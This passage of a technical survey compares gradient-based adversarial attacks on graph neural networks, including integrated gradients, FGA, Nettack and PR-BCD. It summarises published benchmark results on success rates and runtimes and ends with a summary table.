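The benchmark includes neither JSMA nor IG-JSMA. The most useful test of integrated gradients since 2019 is *Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks*, from 2023. It compares Nettack, FGA, SGA and the loss-gradient version of the integrated-gradient attack, all limited to edge flips. The researchers attacked 25 random targets on each of five splits, with up to 20 flips per target in direct attacks, and measured how many flips an attacker needed to reach a given success rate.

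The integrated-gradient attack needed the fewest flips overall against the eight tested classifiers, and the paper suggests that an adversary would prefer it. But it was so slow that it produced no results on PubMed. On CiteSeer, it finished against an ordinary GCN for only one of the three ways of choosing training nodes. For influence attacks, it finished only on PolBlogs, where it was not much better than the other attacks against the most robust classifiers. These results are the best support for averaging gradients edge by edge, but the method's slowness explains why few researchers do so.

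Three newer papers test integrated gradients on other tasks, and the attack does worse or no better there:

- Mafi and colleagues compared changes to node features in 2026. On Cora, the integrated-gradient attack succeeded on 3.5% of the targets at the smallest of five budgets and 13.0% at the largest. Nettack went from 8.0% to 19.5%. On CiteSeer, the integrated-gradient attack took 524 seconds per target and reached at most 6.0%.
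- Dang and colleagues, also in 2026, tried to lower a network's confidence without changing the predicted class. Integrated gradients failed on every target and took a very long time. FGA reduced confidence substantially but failed on a fair number of targets.
- *Transferable Hypergraph Attack via Injecting Nodes into Pivotal Hyperedges* (2025) tests both attacks on hypergraphs, in which one link can join many nodes. The integrated-gradient attack did more damage than FGA in five of eight comparisons on two versions of Cora, but the two were usually within about a point and a half of each other. Neither was reliably better than random changes.

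The first two tests suggest that averaged gradients are not always better than ordinary ones, but they provide little evidence about edge flips meant to change a class, where averaging should help most. None of these tests includes plain JSMA. For a single target, JSMA ranks edges in the same order as the loss gradient, so FGA's results are probably a good guide to how JSMA would perform if it rescored edges after every flip.

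GradArgmax is also missing from the recent comparisons. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* leaves it out on the grounds that FGA and SGA already perform better.

The final table summarises the attacks on single nodes. The times are for one flip at each of 50 targets in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, first on Cora and then on PubMed.

| Attack | What it uses to score a flip | Rescores after each flip | Time | Best evidence |
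|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | Gradient of the target's loss | Yes | 0.4 s, 14 s | Second on citation graphs and first on heterophilous graphs in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark |
| GradArgmax | Gradient of the loss | Unclear | Not in the benchmark | 93% to 95% of the greatest possible damage on citation graphs when Dai and colleagues allowed one edge removal |
| SGA | Gradient on a small subgraph, linear surrogate | Yes | 17 s, 18 s | First of the three attacks that finished on OGB-arXiv |
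| JSMA | Gradient of the class probabilities | Unclear | Not in the benchmark | 96% of 100 Cora targets in Wu and colleagues' test, with an unstated budget |
| IG-JSMA | Gradient averaged along a path | No | Not in the benchmark | All 100 Cora targets in the same test; the loss-gradient version needed the fewest flips in a 2023 comparison |
| Nettack | Exact margin on a linear surrogate | Yes | 20 s, 424 s | First on citation graphs in the benchmark, but sixth of seven on heterophilous graphs |
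| GOttack | Exact margin for about a quarter of the nodes | Yes | 8 s, 154 s | Close to Nettack against a GCN on citation graphs, in less time |
| PGD | Gradients of fractional flips for all pairs | Adjusts all flips together | 111 s, 4,115 s | Stronger than a greedy attack on whole graphs in Xu and colleagues' 2019 test; weak against single nodes |
| PR-BCD | Gradients of fractional flips for a random block of pairs | Adjusts the block together | 159 s, 174 s | Highest one-flip success rate against a GCN on Cora and CiteSeer without retraining |
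| L¹D-RND | Node degree and feature totals | Yes, without a model | 0.2 s, 2 s | Best in 37 of 90 defended settings on citation graphs |
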